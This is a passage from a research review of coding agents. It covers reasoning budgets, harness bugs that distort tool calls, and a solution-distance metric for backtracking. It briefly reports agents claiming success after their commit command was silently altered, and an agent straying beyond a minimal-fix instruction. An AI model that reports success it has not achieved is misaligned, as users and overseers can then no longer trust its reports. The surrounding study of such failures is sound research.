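Limiting an agent's tokens has the same drawback, since a limit cuts short its actions along with its reasoning. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), coding agents resolved between 63.0% and 82.4% of tasks, with better results under looser limits. Telling the agent its budget worked no better than adding a placebo sentence with no useful content, but the placebo raised the success rate by 7.2 points compared with no added sentence. That gain could be due to chance, because it was one of several comparisons. It's still a good reason to include a placebo when testing AWS's reasoning nudge or any other prompt, especially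 if the expected effect is only a few points.

### Do models compound their own errors?

The AWS warning depends partly on the idea that a model builds on its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. But without intermediate reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

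Some decline of this sort is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can do before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is roughly:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance (*s* = 0.5) of getting through about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of getting through about 693. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the task went on.

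To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors. Because the researchers controlled the share of errors, this is evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Larger models did better in long conversations, but the planted errors still made them less accurate.

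The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. Another possibility is that the models paid little attention to earlier turns. The set-up removed their reasoning from those turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason before answering.

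So reasoning can protect a model from its own errors, at least in this task. But the prompt contains every number the model needs, and the planted errors were in earlier answers, not in the current reasoning. An agent that wrongly assumes what an unopened file contains can reason carefully from that assumption, make no further mistakes, and still get a wrong result.

### Plans that agents don't follow

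An agent's actions can also depart from its reasoning when it makes a plan and then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and passed each plan to an ordinary agent loop modelled on ReAct. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the steps in order, allowing other actions in between.

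The researchers report that 22–45% of runs preserved the plan's structure on three of the four benchmarks, but their detailed results go as low as 12.1%, for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench. Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

These figures are rough. The researchers compared the program's verdicts on 100 runs with those of two people, using kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 between the program and one person, 0.34 between the program and the other, and only 0.35 between the two people, so it's apparently hard for anyone to decide whether an agent has followed its plan.

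Abandoning a plan isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A plan written before the agent has looked at anything rests partly on guesses, and the AWS warning implies that the agent should revise it as evidence comes in. Oota and colleagues tested one control program that follows a fixed plan and another that can revise the plan after each step. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each one solved, with the fixed plan first:

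| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.0 / 66.2 | 51.5 / 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 37.2 / 39.5 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 24.7 / 17.0 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 37.2 / 38.9 | 36.4 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 36.4 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 4.8 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 11.4 |

Revising the plan helped all three models with household tasks, but two of them fixed more bugs when they didn't revise it. The two programs also differ in other ways, such as plan length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It is still evidence against the idea that an agent always benefits from reconsidering its plan after every step.

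The same study varied reasoning only at the point where the model chose a type of plan from the task description alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a lower success rate when it thought before this choice, 65.6% instead of 72.1% on ALFWorld and 38.4% instead of 46.0% on WebArena. For the other models, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. This is some of the best evidence for a cautious version of the AWS claim, because the model was thinking about an environment it hadn't yet seen, but it comes from only one model on two benchmarks.

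In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe failures in terms very close to the AWS warning: "plausible reasoning becomes decoupled from tool feedback" or from the state of the files. They ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks, mostly office work, data analysis and coding, and added 106 runs of OpenAI's Codex agent, for a total of 5,194 runs. Among the failed runs, 24.6% included a tool error or blocked command from which the agent didn't recover properly, and 11.1% had plausible reasoning but lacked the required output. The most common fault was output that broke the required format, found in 36.4% of failed runs.

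Those percentages don't show that long reasoning caused the failures. Yao and colleagues didn't relate the failures to reasoning length, and they present their results as descriptive, not causal. An agent that ignores an error message may well have reasoned too little. The harness also matters a lot. The same eight models averaged 76.2 out of 100 in the best of the six harnesses and 52.4 in the worst.

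### When extra reasoning helps and when it hurts

Extra reasoning helps most when the model already has the facts and must carry out many dependent steps. In the adding task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four additions in one turn without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025, reached 2,176. A coding agent does similar work when it traces a value through code it has already read.

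More reasoning can also help an agent decide which facts to get. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 completed more tasks and made fewer failed searches at higher effort. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-luna needed an average of 21.5 model calls for tasks it could solve in 5.4 at low effort, and Sun and colleagues calculate that this cost 4.58 times as much. This result fits AWS's description of redundant tool calls.

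The risk is greatest when the conversation lacks a fact that the answer depends on, or contains something irrelevant that looks important. More reasoning can't supply the missing fact, and it gives the model more time to reason its way to a wrong answer. Longer reasoning may also do harm when the model starts with a wrong approach. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of legal agents, GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort and then got worse at the top setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at high effort than at medium, but its results at maximum were slightly better than at either. On a few tasks, accuracy at the top setting fell to less than half its level at medium effort, which the researchers attributed to extra reasoning that entrenched a wrong approach. The study had only ten tasks, so chance could explain much of this variation, but the researchers' explanation is plausible and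 worth testing on more tasks.

On easy tasks, the main harm is the added cost. Among tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They recommend starting at the lowest level and moving up only after an attempt fails a check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark they tested. The method needs a reliable way to detect failed attempts, which benchmarks provide but much real work doesn't.

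## How the software around a model can mislead it

Gupta and colleagues regard the intent-execution gap as a central problem in building agents. This gap occurs when the harness does something other than the action described in the model's reasoning and tool call, or when it gives the model an inaccurate account of what happened.

### An edit in the wrong places and a missing test result

In one of the paper's examples, a model means to replace a single occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently replaces every match. Suppose a program calls `load(path)` in three places, and only the call in the parser needs a new setting. The model sends the old text and the new text, and the harness changes all three calls and returns "edit succeeded". If a test of the export code then fails, the model has good reason to conclude that its edit wasn't the cause, because the conversation shows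 no change outside the parser. It may then start repairing export code that worked before the edit.

In the other example, the harness shortens a long output and removes the test failure that the model needs to see. Suppose it keeps the first 200 of 900 lines of test output, and the failing test appears on line 850. The model receives a list of passing tests and submits its patch.

In both cases, the agent reasons soundly from a false premise. Thinking for longer wouldn't expose the error. A reasoning nudge might not help either, since the agent in the second example did run the tests.

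Similar failures happen outside benchmarks. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 widely discussed issues from four open-source projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. It found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the harness handled the response badly. In 108 of them, the largest group, the agent seemed to run normally but produced a wrong result without warning. In one Codex report, the harness summarized a long conversation but left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user.

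These reports can't show how common such failures are, because people report only what they notice. Even when a failure is reported, people often disagree about the cause. Chen and colleagues found that users frequently asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes attributed the same bug to the model.

### SSA's rules for tool results and edits

SSA returns the result of every shell command in a fixed structure containing the command, status, exit code, output and any error text. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, usually zero for success. Without one, a command that crashed before printing anything can look the same as one that had nothing to print. If a command times out, SSA returns any available output from before the timeout. The model still has to interpret the exit code. For example, the search program grep returns a non-zero code when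 it works correctly but finds no match.

When an output is too long, SSA cuts the middle and keeps the start and the end. Test programs usually print their summary last, so this rule prevents the mistake in the 900-line example. An error message in the middle of a long build log can still be cut.

SSA's editor ties each edit to neighbouring lines and rejects a request that matches only part of a line, so a request to replace `total` can't alter `subtotal` by accident. It also rejects a request that matches several places and prompts the model for more context. In the `load(path)` example, the model would have to send the call together with a nearby line that occurs only in the parser.

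After each successful edit, the harness returns a diff, which lists the lines the edit added and removed. In the same example, a diff would have shown three changes instead of the expected one. A diff isn't enough by itself, according to Amazon Science, because the files have already changed by the time the model receives it. The model then has to undo the edit, repair it or carry on with damaged code, and the mistake stays in the conversation. Rejecting a doubtful edit usually requires only another tool call.

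SSA's editor tolerates differences in spacing and indentation between the text the model quotes and the text in the file. This avoids many needless rejections, but indentation has meaning in Python, so a loose match can still produce the wrong edit. The model may catch such a mistake in the diff.

The rules also have a large gap because they apply only to edits made through the editing tools. SSA's agents have a shell, where a command can replace every match in a file without any of these checks. On Terminal-Bench-2, the GPT models have no separate editor.

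These rules are all sensible, but the paper doesn't compare scores with and without each one. Amazon Science reports that SSA outperformed two popular open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2. Since those harnesses also differ from SSA in their prompts and tools, the comparison can't show how much the feedback and editing rules contributed.

### Tools that suit one model family

Some mismatches arise because models have learned to use tools in different ways. GPT models tend to edit code with a command called apply_patch, which takes a specially formatted list of lines to remove and add. Amazon Science says they perform worse without this format, but doesn't say by how much.

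Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, so AWS gave it separate tools for reading, editing and creating them. Grok also confused line numbers with file contents, so AWS turned the numbers off. According to the printed description of Grok's reading tool, lines are still numbered, so either that description or the account in the main text is out of date. Grok uses various names for the parameters that set the start and end of a line range, so SSA accepts any similar name instead of rejecting the call.

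Even when Grok used its own tools, nearly 44% of its calls to file_write, the tool for creating files, failed on SWE-Bench-Verified. The tool can't overwrite an existing file or write outside the project's workspace. Attempts to put temporary scripts in /tmp caused 74% of the errors, and attempts to rewrite existing files caused the other 26%.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as a mismatch with the tool's rules, not a failure of reasoning, and note that the model can recover by trying again. That seems right, since the harness refuses the call openly and the agent isn't left with a false belief about which files exist. But the errors waste turns, and they suggest that the separate tools still don't fit Grok very well. Allowing file_write to create files in /tmp would remove about three quarters of the errors.

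### How a stray token misled gpt-oss-120b

The failure the paper describes in most detail involves gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. AWS ran it on its own machines with vLLM, an open-source program that serves a model's output to other software. In the first tests on SWE-Bench-Verified, the model solved the task in 42% of runs, far below OpenAI's published 62%.

The first clue came from the server's cache. Each request repeats the earlier conversation, so the server can reuse most of its previous work, and the reused share should rise towards 100%. With gpt-oss it sometimes fell to zero partway through a run, which meant that the conversation SSA sent back no longer matched the one the server had stored. The difference had to come from the model's latest message. The logs then showed tool calls with no arguments, and others with pieces of formatting code in the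 tool's name.

The gpt-oss models generate reasoning, tool calls and final answers in a single stream, using a format called Harmony. Control tokens mark where each part begins and what kind it is. The server has to convert this stream into separate structured messages for the harness. If a control token is missing or in the wrong place, the server can parse one part as another.

Gupta and colleagues show the consequences using a bug from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The model tried to read lines 340 to 380 of add.py to find the code that handles powers. It called the file_read tool, but a stray control token appeared after the tool's name. The server parsed the token and the next word, "commentary", as part of the name. SSA had no tool with that name, so it returned an error.

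The model couldn't see the stray token, so the error looked like its own mistake. Its next reasoning included the line "Actually the tool name is file_read. Use that," although it had used the right name the first time. The second call also failed to run, and on the third turn the model searched the repository for related code, abandoning its attempt to read the file at least temporarily.

According to the paper, the second call failed because the model put it in the part of the stream reserved for reasoning. That can't be the full explanation, because the printed record shows the search call in the same part, and that call ran.

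A corrupted call also stays in the conversation. On each turn, SSA sends the conversation back as structured text, and the server rebuilds the model's input from it. A control token that has leaked into a tool's name comes back as ordinary characters, with nothing to identify it to the server as a former control token.

AWS fixed the fault by stopping bad output before it entered the conversation. The server now returns an explicit error when it can't interpret the stream, and SSA requests a new response. After the fix, the model resolved 64.64% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.87 points. That is a gain of 22.6 points, or about 113 more bugs fixed in one pass through the benchmark's 500 tasks.

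The paper is inconsistent about where the stray token came from. One passage attributes it to the model, which is more likely to generate a misplaced token when its output is set to be highly random, as it was here. According to a figure caption, the server inserted it. The parsing errors fell to zero with a corrected build of vLLM and the same agent configuration, and the researchers conclude that the server was at fault. Even if the model did generate the token, the server turned a malformed message into what looked like a normal tool call.

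This is the paper's clearest measured case of an agent being drawn away from its task, and excessive reasoning didn't cause it. The printed reasoning for each of these turns is only a sentence or two long. The paper doesn't count how many failed runs involved an abandoned step like this one, so some of the lost points may have come from empty calls and wasted turns. It also doesn't separate the effect of the corrected build from the effect of the retries. Still, repairing the serving software raised the score by more than 20 points, while the paper doesn't report a measured gain from the reasoning nudge.

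### Commands that change before they run

AWS could investigate the gpt-oss failure at the token level because it ran the server itself. A trajectory normally contains only the call the model generated and the result returned. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen to a command between those two points.

A command may pass through the tool's own encoding, a wrapper added by the harness, a shell, the operating system and the program that runs it. Any of these can change the command. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test` instead of printing the word.

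The researchers replaced the program that would have run each command with a probe that recorded what it received and executed nothing. They compared the command as sent with the command as received, using the receiving program's rules, because two different strings can mean the same thing. They define intent as the call the model generated, which is narrower than AWS's definition. If the model writes a faulty command and the harness delivers it intact, they count the error as the model's.

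The main data came from six developers at one company, who used Codex and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on Windows for 11 weeks. Of 47,828 shell calls, 11,982 contained the kinds of text most likely to be altered, such as quotation marks, backslashes or long blocks of code. The software changed 1,199 of these, or 10% of the at-risk calls and about 2.5% of all calls. When Claude Code's shell tool merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error in 535 of 663 cases.

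All ten harnesses in the study altered some calls, but six did so only on Windows. On Linux, commands that a harness passed directly to the Bash shell arrived intact, including all 161,214 Codex calls from an outside developer's sessions. SSA wasn't among the ten, and AWS ran its experiments in Linux containers, so most of these faults wouldn't have affected its results.

One example that could matter for benchmark comparisons is in Terminus-2, the harness used for Anthropic's published Terminal-Bench scores for Sonnet 4.6. Terminus-2 types commands into a live terminal, where a tab or an exclamation mark can trigger a shortcut that changes the command. Yang and colleagues found altered commands in 137 of 4,356 scored trials from public leaderboard runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness.

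In one of the study's judging methods, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read the trajectories of 102 production failures and attributed 97 of them (95.1%) to the agent's model. Human annotators, with some corrections from execution evidence, traced 56 of the same failures to the execution path. Two other judging methods attributed more failures to the path but were little better than guessing. One of them attributed 49 failures to the path and was wrong about 20.

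The sample also doesn't show how often the path is at fault in general, because it contains only failures with visible errors and the researchers drew it separately from each category of their method's verdicts. They also applied the method to all 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error. It attributed 306 to the path and 84 to the model; the rest arose when one program called another. In the human-labelled sample, the method had correctly identified 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. However, parsing errors affected fewer than 1% of all calls. The results are strong evidence that software often causes this type of failure, but not that it causes most agent failures.

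These faults can derail an agent much as the stray token did. After the 306 failures, the agents retried and recovered in 162 cases, retried and gave up in 30, and didn't retry in 114. In a separate experiment, 13 models had to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks. All wrote a correct command, but the software altered it. Only one of 39 runs saved the right message, and in 19 runs the agent reported success anyway.

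Yang and colleagues also built a repair, which delivers a command in a form that the faulty step can't alter, or refuses to run it. They replayed failed benchmark runs with the agent's actions held fixed. The repair turned 137 of the 173 failures with an altered command into passes, but none of the 187 failures without one. This is good evidence that the altered commands caused failures. But the researchers designed the tasks to trigger such faults, so the results can't show how much the repair would help in ordinary work.

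The researchers tested AWS's structured feedback on the same benchmark. Across six combinations of software and task, with three models, agents passed 357 of 1,503 attempts without repair, 360 with structured feedback and 615 with the researchers' own method. The test didn't include SSA's editing rules, and most of it ran on Windows. But it does expose a weakness in the feedback, because an accurate exit code describes the command that ran, which may not be the one the model sent.

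### Do shared principles outlast tuning for one model?

Amazon Science argues that many improvements tailored to one model help less or even do harm when a newer model replaces it, so developers should look for principles that work across model families and keep working as models improve. SSA's results give this some support, since the same basic harness matched or exceeded most published scores, including those of models released after the paper's first version. But AWS also adapted tools and prompts to each family, so we can't tell from the scores how much the shared rules contributed.

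Several studies have tested whether a harness tuned with one model helps another. In each, software revised the harness while one model used it, and the researchers then tested the harness, unchanged, with other models. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and tried it on six other models. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, by 3.8 points (GPT-4.1) to 23.3 points (GLM-5). In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%.

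Other results are less encouraging. *AutoSaddler* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to tune harnesses by three methods, then ran them with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One method raised the success rate from 30.0% to 35.6%, but the other two reached only 31.4% and 30.2%. *MaD-RSI* (2026) cites earlier findings that changes aimed at one model's weaknesses may do little for other models or make them worse.

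Tuning with one model evidently sometimes produces changes that help other models too. AWS could reply that the changes that transferred were general improvements the tuning happened to find, which is how *HarnessCompass* interprets its own result. None of these results shows whether such changes still help after several generations of models.

The best harness still varies a lot between models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in a simpler one, PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. With one scored attempt per task, chance could explain Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands, but it is unlikely to explain the 38-point swing between the two harnesses. A harness from the model's own developer wasn't reliably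 the best either. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex didn't give GPT its highest score on any of them.

The same study supports one of AWS's shared principles. Li and colleagues examined matched runs and concluded that the outcome usually depended more on whether the harness returned a failure in a form the model could use than on whether the model could repair the error. PI has no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs stalled on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit without its contents.

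Researchers could test whether such principles last by removing one of SSA's rules at a time, such as the diff after each edit, and measuring how much performance drops with older and newer models from the same family. If the drop shrank with each generation, that would suggest the rule was compensating for a temporary weakness. Some rules should last longer than others. A stronger model may learn to send unambiguous edits even when the harness doesn't require them, but it still can't read a test result that the harness has deleted.

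## Measuring when an agent moves away from a correct solution

Gupta and colleagues devised a measure called solution distance because a pass rate can't show whether an agent found a correct fix and then lost it. Solution distance tracks how much of a known correct fix is missing from the code after each edit. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring agents going off course, but it measures the code, not the model's reasoning, so a rise in distance doesn't show that the agent had reasoned for too long.

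### How solution distance works

Solution distance treats a fix as a set of line changes. For each correct fix *P*, the researchers build a set τ(*P*). Each element contains a file name, whether the line was added or deleted, and the line's text without leading or trailing spaces. Blank lines don't count. Replacing a line counts as two changes because a patch deletes the old line and adds the new one.

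After each edit, they compare the agent's code with the original code and build the same kind of set, *d*(*t*). Here *t* is the position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, counted in rounds of the agent's loop. The distance is:

*D*(*t*) = 1 − max |*d*(*t*) ∩ τ(*P*)| / |τ(*P*)|

For each correct fix the researchers know of, they calculate the share of its changes that the current code already contains. The distance is 1 minus the largest of these shares. It starts at 1, when the agent has changed nothing, and reaches 0 when the code contains every change in at least one known fix.

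The one-line Astropy bug is the simplest case. GPT-5.4 made both changes, one deletion and one addition, in a single edit, so the distance went straight from 1 to 0. If a later edit had removed the new line, the distance would have risen again, which the researchers call backtracking.

The formula divides by the number of changes in the known fix, so anything extra the agent adds doesn't affect the result. Gupta and colleagues considered a stricter formula, the Jaccard distance, which divides by all the changes in either set. If an agent makes both Astropy changes and adds four lines of comments, its Jaccard distance is 4/6, or about 0.67, even though it fixed the bug. With the formula they chose, the distance is 0. They preferred the lenient version because agents often add comments, small clean-ups and debugging scripts, which are hard to filter out without losing parts of real fixes.

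### Collecting correct fixes and replaying the runs

Nobody can list every version of the code that passes the tests, so the researchers built the set of known fixes from their own runs. The original 21 models made a total of 105 attempts at each task, and every successful attempt supplied one correct fix. The researchers then merged fixes that were nearly identical.

On SWE-Bench-Verified, at least one attempt succeeded on 474 of the 500 tasks, and those tasks averaged about 82 successes each. On SWE-Bench-Pro, 562 of the 731 tasks had at least one success, and those averaged about 60. For the remaining tasks, the only known fix was the one supplied with the benchmark.

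About 31% of the changes in these patches were in files that appeared neither in the original code nor in the benchmark's own fix, such as scripts the agents had written to reproduce the bug. If the researchers had kept all these changes, an agent could almost never have reached distance 0, because it would have had to recreate another agent's debugging script line by line. They therefore dropped changes to such files unless at least 30% of the runs had created the same file.

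They also needed to know what the code looked like after each edit. A trajectory contains the agent's tool calls but no snapshots of the files, so they wrote software that applies each edit to an in-memory copy of the original files, whether the agent used an editor, a patch command or the shell. This allows the measured distance to rise when an agent deletes its own fix. A simpler method would credit each line of the final patch from the moment it first appears in a tool call, but the distance could then never rise, and an agent that deleted its own fix would seem to have made steady progress.

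Small errors in the replay can distort the measured distance. In an internal test, a cruder way of comparing files made the distance at the end of runs about 0.2 too high. When models gave full file paths and the software didn't shorten them, no change matched and the distance stayed at 1.

For successful runs, the researchers set the final distance to 0 because the tests have shown that the final code is correct. This removes some replay errors, but an edit that the software missed can then look like sudden progress at the end. Terminal-Bench-2 has no distance figures because its tasks don't come with fixes in a form the method can use.

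### Three edits to a Django command

Most fixes need more than one edit. The task django-11292 concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's management commands could skip certain system checks, but only through a hidden setting. Dufresne proposed making the setting available to anyone typing a command in *Add --skip-checks option to management commands*.

Claude Opus 4.6 added the option in three edits, in quick succession, a little over a quarter of the way through its run. One known fix for this task has eight changes in three places. The table compares the agent's code with that fix alone, then with all the known fixes:

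| Point in the run | Changes matched (of 8) | Distance from this fix | Distance from the nearest known fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first edit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first edit | 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| After the second edit | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the third edit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ after the first edit because 22 of the 104 successful attempts, out of 105 in total, used a shorter fix with only six changes. Opus 4.6 had made two of those six, so its distance from the shorter fix was 1 − 2/6, or 0.667. After the second edit, the eight-change fix was the nearest again. The distance stayed at 0 through the agent's last three edits.

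Allowing several fixes is fairer to the agent, since it shouldn't have to copy the benchmark's own solution. But the target can then change during a run, so a falling distance shows that the code has become more similar to some correct solution, not necessarily the one the agent was aiming for.

### Splitting the average distance into two parts

Researchers usually want to average the distance over many runs, but the average can be high either because agents haven't found a fix yet or because they found one and then moved away from it. The October version of the paper separates these two cases.

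For a run *r*, let *M*ᵣ(*t*) be the lowest distance the run has reached so far. This can only fall or stay level. Let *B*ᵣ(*t*) be the gap between the current distance and that best value:

*B*ᵣ(*t*) = *D*ᵣ(*t*) − *M*ᵣ(*t*)

The gap is never negative, because the current distance can't be lower than the lowest so far. Moving *M*ᵣ to the other side gives *D*ᵣ = *M*ᵣ + *B*ᵣ for every run, and averaging over all the runs gives:

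mean distance = mean best-so-far distance + mean backtracking

Suppose that halfway through, one agent hasn't edited anything and another has written a complete fix and deleted it. Both have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 1, as if neither had made any progress. Splitting it gives a mean best-so-far distance of 0.5 and mean backtracking of 0.5. Backtracking can't be negative, so if its mean is 0 throughout, no agent ever moved away from the correct solution.

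Gupta and colleagues take the first part a step further. For any threshold θ between 0 and 1, let *S*(θ, *t*) be the share of runs that have not yet got as close as θ. They prove that the mean best-so-far distance equals the average of these shares over all thresholds:

mean best-so-far distance = ∫₀¹ *S*(θ, *t*) dθ

A run whose best distance is 0.3 has missed every threshold below 0.3, and those thresholds cover 0.3 of the range from 0 to 1. The total length of the missed thresholds therefore equals the run's best distance, and averaging over runs proves the formula. This lets the researchers plot when runs typically got halfway to a fix, or nine tenths of the way, without later reversals affecting the curves.

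Each edit changes the gap and the distance by the same amount, except that the gap can't go below 0. An edit that raises the distance by 0.4 adds 0.4 to the gap. Later progress closes the gap first, and any further progress sets a new best distance.

The tables in the paper use a simpler measure, called the backtracking rate below. It is the percentage of edits that raised the distance, out of all edits that changed it. This measure ignores size, so losing one line out of fifty counts as much as losing an entire fix. The researchers also define a version weighted by size, which divides the total increase in distance by the total movement in both directions.

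### One fix lost and another removed on purpose

Two runs by Google's Gemini models show that backtracking can have very different results. In the first, Gemini 3 Flash worked on django-14140, a bug in the objects that Django uses to represent conditions in a database query. The deconstruct method breaks such an object into parts. The Django contributor jonathan-golorry reported in *Combining Q() objects with boolean expressions crashes* that the method treated objects with one condition differently from those with several, which caused errors.

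About 15% of the way through its run, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the benchmark's own fix exactly. All 12 changes matched, so the distance fell to 0, and the agent would have passed if it had submitted then. At 46%, it replaced the fix with a seven-line guard that tested for several conditions. Only one of the 12 changes remained, so the distance rose to 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The agent trimmed the guard in three more edits but didn't restore the simpler fix, and the run failed.

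Only about 30 of 105 attempts at this task succeeded, and 22 of those used the same rewrite that the agent had discarded. Gupta and colleagues describe the agent's edits in this run but not the reasoning that preceded them. The run is therefore a clear example of an agent leaving a correct solution, but it can't show whether excessive reasoning was the cause.

The second run has an equally large reversal but ends better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on the one-line Astropy bug, astropy-12907. It made the correct replacement 13% of the way through, and its test script passed. Then it tried a more complicated example, and the output still looked wrong. At 27% it restored the original file to see how the unfixed code behaved, which removed its fix.

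The agent found a separate bug in the same file by testing a smaller piece of the program. The code used a function called np.roll to shift the contents of a table, but didn't specify a direction. Without one, np.roll treats the whole table as one long row, shifts it, and splits it back into rows. For example, shifting a table with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) down by one row should give (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a direction, the function gives (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which puts the numbers in the wrong columns.

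The agent corrected this at 61%, then put back its first fix and passed the tests. Its distances split as follows:

| State of the code | Distance | Best so far | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First fix in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original file restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second bug fixed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both bugs fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four edits changed the distance and one of them raised it, so the run's backtracking rate is 25%. Weighting the edits by size gives a rate of one third.

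The value of 0.5 is odd because the code at that moment contained none of the fix the task required. It matched two of the four changes in a known fix for both bugs, so the agent got half credit for repairing the bug it hadn't been asked to fix.

Whether this agent strayed from its task depends on how strictly one reads the instructions. Its instructions were to make the minimal changes needed to resolve the issue, and one line would have been enough. But a maintainer might be glad to learn of the second bug, even if they would prefer a separate patch for it. Gupta's team regard the reversal as a deliberate and useful experiment, though they note that it delayed the solution. The reversal also came from behaviour that AWS's reasoning nudge is meant to encourage, because the agent checked its work with a tool when it could have stopped. A rise in solution distance therefore shouldn't count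 as an error until someone has examined what the agent was doing.

### How much backtracking each model does

In successful runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, the backtracking rate ranged from 0.9% for GPT-5.2-codex to 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT models were all below 3%, and the Claude models were between 4% and 10%. This table compares five models on two benchmarks:

| Model | Backtracking rate, SWE-Bench-Verified (%) | Backtracking rate, SWE-Bench-Pro (%) | pass@1, SWE-Bench-Verified (%) | pass@1, SWE-Bench-Pro (%) |
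|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9 | 2.7 | 78.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2 | 1.7 | 80.8 | 54.0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 77.6 | 51.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 80.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 0.9 | 0.3 | 76.8 | 53.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had the same pass@1 on SWE-Bench-Verified, but Gemini's backtracking rate was about 50% higher. GPT-5.4's pass@1 was within a percentage point of theirs, and its backtracking rate was only 1.2% in the June version of the paper. Gupta and colleagues conclude that backtracking is roughly independent of how many tasks a model solves.

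The paper's figures support this for SWE-Bench-Verified. Across the 21 models in the June version, the correlation between backtracking rate and pass@1 is about +0.3, so if anything the models that backtracked more did slightly better. On Deep-SWE, the correlation across 17 newer models is about −0.45. GPT-6 Astra had both the lowest backtracking rate there (0.2%) and the highest pass@1 (77.7%), but Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest backtracking rate (2.0%) and still solved more tasks than most of the models. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance, and the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how backtracking affects a run.

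The SWE-Bench-Verified ranking doesn't depend entirely on the replay software. The researchers also labelled every tool call that undid an earlier edit, such as a command restoring a file to its original state. They excluded cases where the agent set its changes aside and later restored them. In the June version, these calls came to 14.0% of edits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7% for Opus 4.6 and 6.1% for Sonnet 4.6, with the GPT models near zero. This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro undoes more of its work than the other models, but the label, like the distance measure, can't distinguish mistakes from experiments.

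Some of the difference between model families may come from their tools. If an agent replaces one correct fix with another in a single edit, the distance stays at 0 and no backtracking is recorded. If it deletes the old fix before writing the new one, the deletion counts as backtracking. The GPT models' patch command can delete and add many lines at once, which may keep their backtracking rates down.

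#### Why the rates fall on harder benchmarks

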